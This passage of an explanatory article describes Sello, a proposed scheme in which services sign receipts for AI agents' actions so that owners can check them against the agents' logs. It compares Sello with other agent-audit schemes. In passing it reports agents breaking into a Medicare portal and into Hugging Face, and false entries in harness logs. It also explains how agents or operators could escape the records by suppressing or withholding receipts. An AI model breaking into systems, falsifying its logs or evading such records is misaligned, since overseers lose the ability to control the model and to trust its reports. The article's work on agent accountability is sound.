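Receipts forged between the theft and the revocation still pass verification. The registry could date the revocation back to the theft, but that would also cancel the wholesaler's genuine receipts from the same period. A wholesaler could also falsely claim that its key was stolen to disown an embarrassing receipt, much as an agent's operator could with a signed web request.

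### What the receipt proves about the awnings

The receipt proves that someone with the wholesaler's key signed a statement about an order, and that nobody has changed the statement since. According to the statement, a caller with the shopkeeper's token placed an order with a particular hash, and the wholesaler accepted it.

That is enough to test the agent's own log. If the log lists an order for one awning, the shopkeeper can hash that order and find that the result doesn't match the receipt, which means either the log or the receipt is wrong. The shopkeeper could also ask the wholesaler for the original order and hash that. The wholesaler can't substitute a different order, because its hash wouldn't match the signed one. In *Hearsay*, a similar comparison exposed most of the false entries in harness logs, but only inside a sandbox. Figuera suggests comparing receipts with agents' logs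 but has not built a tool for it.

Figuera's receipts contain a hash of the order instead of the order itself, to keep them small and to limit what someone can reconstruct from them. A shopkeeper with only the receipt could test a guess that the order was for two awnings, but the hash would match only if every other detail were also right, including the delivery note.

Like other receiver records, the receipt doesn't show why the agent ordered two awnings. It also doesn't show whether the shopkeeper approved this order or whether the awnings arrived.

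A receipt establishes only that somebody presented the token, and that could have been an employee of the operator rather than the agent. Any shop the agent visited also has a copy of the token. If the same token works elsewhere, a dishonest shop could place orders with it, and the receipts would look like the agent's.

Some sellers can already issue a simpler receipt. x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* documents an extension to x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web content. The seller's server signs an offer before payment and a receipt after it. The receipt contains the page's address, the payer's wallet address, the payment network and the time. The price is only in the offer, so a buyer has to keep both to prove overcharging. The server returns the receipt to the paying client, which may be the agent, so a compromised agent could throw it away. Sello avoids that weakness by publishing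 receipts where the agent can't delete them.

### What the benchmarks measure

Figuera timed the cryptography on an Apple laptop, in ten runs of 1,000 receipts. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds, and checking one took 0.28. The slowest 1% of creations took more than about 1.5 milliseconds. At these speeds, an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. A complete signed entry was 467 bytes, whatever the size of the order.

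These figures cover only the cryptography, not how the system performs in use. The log was a stand-in running inside the same program, so the times exclude sending receipts over a network and waiting for a real log to add them. No real agent or shop took part. The benchmarks do answer the possible objection that the cryptography is too slow, because half a millisecond is negligible next to the time an online purchase takes.

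### Missing receipts

An agent leaves no receipts if it uses only services that don't issue them. It also leaves none for what it does on the operator's own computers. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it the protocol's most fundamental limitation. An owner who finds an empty log can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted somewhere else.

Figuera sketches a partial remedy in which the token would name a few services that must publish a "heartbeat" every few seconds while the agent is working. A gap would suggest interference. But the operator might be able to block the heartbeats, and even an unbroken series would not reveal a visit to a shop outside the scheme.

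Receipts can also go missing after a service has issued them. The log's proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree, but not that the log returned every matching entry. If the log holds twenty receipts for the shopkeeper's token and returns ten, all ten pass every check. The log's operator might be hiding the others, its search index might have missed them, or the shopkeeper might have asked the wrong log. Rekor, the public log that Figuera chose as a reference, was built for software signatures and may not support searches by token hash without extra infrastructure.

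An owner also has to know which tokens to search for. If the operator obtained a second token for the same agent and didn't disclose it, an ordinary search would miss everything the agent did with that token.

Figuera lists three ways to get a complete set of receipts from a log. The log's operator could sign a statement that its search results are complete. Services could send each receipt to several logs, so that all of them would have to cooperate to hide it. Or the owner could download the whole log and search it, which defeats an operator who withholds entries but would be hard work, because a single service handling 1,000 calls a second would add about 40 gigabytes a day at 467 bytes a receipt.

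None of these remedies helps if the service never issued a receipt. As with the emails in Zhao's example, one genuine receipt could contradict the claim "the agent bought nothing in March", but receipts alone could not support it.

### Dishonest services and lost keys

A wholesaler that has seen the token can invent an order, sign a receipt for it and publish it. To detect this, Figuera suggests looking for receipts from other services. A real purchase would probably also involve a payment company, so the order looks suspicious if that company issued no receipt. This helps only if the payment company takes part in the scheme and isn't colluding with the wholesaler. Figuera accepts that this check is not a cryptographic guarantee.

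The wholesaler could also issue a second receipt for the same genuine order. Figuera tells owners to treat receipts as duplicates if they match in every important field, including the time to the nearest second. Since the wholesaler writes the time, it could presumably get round this rule by putting a different time on the second receipt.

An owner who loses the private key can never read the existing receipts again, because the first version has no recovery mechanism. Theft of the key is arguably worse, because the thief could read every receipt that services had encrypted for that key, and the owner can't withdraw old receipts from the append-only log.

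### Why would a shop issue receipts?

Figuera says that a service wouldn't adopt Sello in 2026, and that none had by May. The comparison with AirTags fails here because Apple makes the iPhones and could build the reporting into all of them, while every online shop would have to decide for itself.

Figuera first considers regulation as an incentive. The EU AI Act's logging rules could lead to an official receipt format, which would make something like Sello compulsory. This seems optimistic, because those rules bind only providers and deployers, and a wholesaler that receives an agent's order is neither. Legislators would need to create a new duty for receiving parties, many of which would object to paying to check someone else's agent.

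Payment is more promising, because shops would have an immediate reason to take part if a payment system settled only sales for which they issued receipts. x402 doesn't make settlement depend on a receipt, but it gives sellers a commercial reason to sign one, because buyers can attach receipts to reviews as proof of purchase. Figuera also thinks owners might pay more to deal with shops that issue receipts, though they would first have to understand what the receipts are for.

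Shops also have reasons not to take part. A customer could use a signed receipt as evidence against them. The header of each Sello receipt is public, so a competitor could estimate how much business the wholesaler does with agents by counting its receipts. A shop that has the token could also search the log for the token's hash and learn at which other participating shops the agent has used it. Figuera suggests that a technique for searching a database without revealing the query might reduce the risks of lookup by token, though it would add a considerable burden. Using a separate token for each shop would be a simpler protection, but the shopkeeper would have to keep all of them.

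### An agent that nobody invited

The agent that got into the Medicare portal had no account there. Under Sello, it would have had no token either, so the portal would have had no owner's key to encrypt a receipt with and no token hash to file it under. According to Sello's documentation, its software for one common type of tool server checks the token before running the tool. That can keep out an agent without a token, but not one that gets in through a flaw elsewhere on the server. An intruder who can run commands on the server might also find the service's signing key and forge receipts.

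The agents that broke into Hugging Face used credentials stolen from other people. If those had been Sello tokens, the receipts would have gone to the owners, who might have noticed activity they had not ordered. But the receipts would also have wrongly attributed that activity to the owners.

A website could still borrow part of the design for visitors without tokens. It could sign its own access log every few minutes and publish the hash in a public log. In a later dispute, it could prove that it had written the relevant entries beforehand and had not changed them. This goes beyond Figuera's proposal and wouldn't identify the visitor. But it would have given investigators of the Medicare breach a record from June that neither side could have revised in September, provided the agency had kept the access log itself.

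### A regulator who cannot read the receipts

A regulator who searched the public log for the awning purchase would find the wholesaler's key identifier, the hash of a token, the log's address and the time of entry. To read the rest, the regulator would need the shopkeeper's help. If the shopkeeper handed over the private key, the regulator could read every receipt that key can decrypt. Sello's documentation also mentions viewing keys that an owner can delegate.

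The shopkeeper would have a related problem in court. The wholesaler signed the encrypted receipt, so a printout of the decrypted text proves little. The court would need the key, or something equivalent, to repeat the decryption.

Figuera proposes to solve this by having the service encrypt each receipt to a regulator as well as to the owner. An official registry would list the regulators' keys. Nobody has built this, and it would create a target for attackers, since one stolen key might open the receipts of everyone in a country. The regulator would also still see only hashes, so to find out what the agent had ordered, it would have to get the order from the wholesaler or the operator.

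The difficulty is greater in the incidents that have caused the most concern. Sello protects an owner who distrusts an operator. OpenAI was both owner and operator when its agents broke into Hugging Face, because it was running its own models in its own tests. If those agents had carried their own tokens, the receipts would have gone to OpenAI, and Hugging Face would have had only whatever records it kept itself.

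### Who holds the key in other schemes

Several other projects issue signed records of agents' actions, and their descriptions sound similar. A useful way to compare them is by who holds the signing key, because that party can sign a false record or sign nothing.

**The agent's side.** In Agent Receipts, an open specification with published software, the platform that runs the agent signs the receipts. Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, puts the signing key in a separate local service that runs beside the agent. Every tool call is supposed to pass through a layer that gets a signature from this service. Gupta concludes that the agent can't act undetected, but that is true only if the agent has no way to act outside this layer. In Gupta's tests, the signed receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of the agent's actions in 85% of episodes, compared with 73% for ordinary log monitoring.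 Such receipts are useful to an operator supervising its own agent, but they are still part of the developer's log.

A gateway sits between the agent and the services it calls. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines a receipt for each decision to allow or refuse a call. Whoever runs the gateway, normally the operator, signs the receipt. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the operator also signs, but an independent custodian keeps the log. The custodian can stop the operator from rewriting old entries, but it can't know about an action that the operator never submitted.

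Signet, a project from Prismer-AI, signs each call with the agent's key, and the server can add its own signature over the call and the response. If different companies hold the two keys, the server can't invent a call, which is an advantage over Sello that signed web requests share. But the documentation offers co-signing for "when you control both sides", and Signet includes a proxy that adds both signatures locally, without any change to the server. Both signatures on a receipt may therefore come from the same party.

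Figuera compares Sello with seven existing schemes and finds that none has a receipt signed by the receiving service. This seems too harsh on Signet, since Figuera also writes that its server can hold a key and sign. Figuera judges the schemes by Sello's own four design goals, so it is unsurprising that only Sello meets them all.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the operator records events and regularly submits a 32-byte hash of them to a public blockchain from its own account. The blockchain does roughly the job of Sello's log and witnesses, but two companies in a dispute needn't have agreed beforehand on a log they both trust. In the tests, an operator that kept a second version of its history escaped detection in all ten cases without the blockchain and in none with it. At assumed prices, recording 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's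 main one. An operator can still delay a batch or refuse to hand over the events behind a hash.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for records of whole sessions, including messages, tool calls, results and any available reasoning. Whoever produces the record signs it, and this will usually be the operator. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that the signature therefore has the usual limits of a seal. Their format would still complement Sello's, because it can include the reasoning and instructions that a shop never receives.

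| Scheme | Who holds the signing key | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Receipts | The agent's platform | Published software |
| Gupta | A component beside the agent | Research prototype |
| Farley | Whoever runs the gateway | Draft specification, with a reference program |
| Emirdag | The operator | Draft specification |
| Prismer-AI's Signet | The agent's side, and optionally the server | Released software |
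| *Agent Flight Recorder* | The operator | Prototype, on a test blockchain |
| Birkholz and colleagues | Whoever records the session | Draft specification, renewed in August 2026 |
| x402 | The seller | Working code |
| Sello | The service the agent calls | Working code with a local log |

Anyone can install Sello's software, whose latest Python release dates from 16 June 2026, and issue test receipts on one computer. The software does not yet check proofs from the live Rekor log or manage services' identities in production. An operator can start using Agent Receipts or Signet alone, as can a seller with x402. But a working Sello receipt needs an issuer that puts the owner's key in the token, a service willing to sign, a log, a registry and an owner who keeps the keys and tokens. Needing all of these is probably as large an obstacle as the lack of incentives, because the first service to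 join gains little until the rest are in place.
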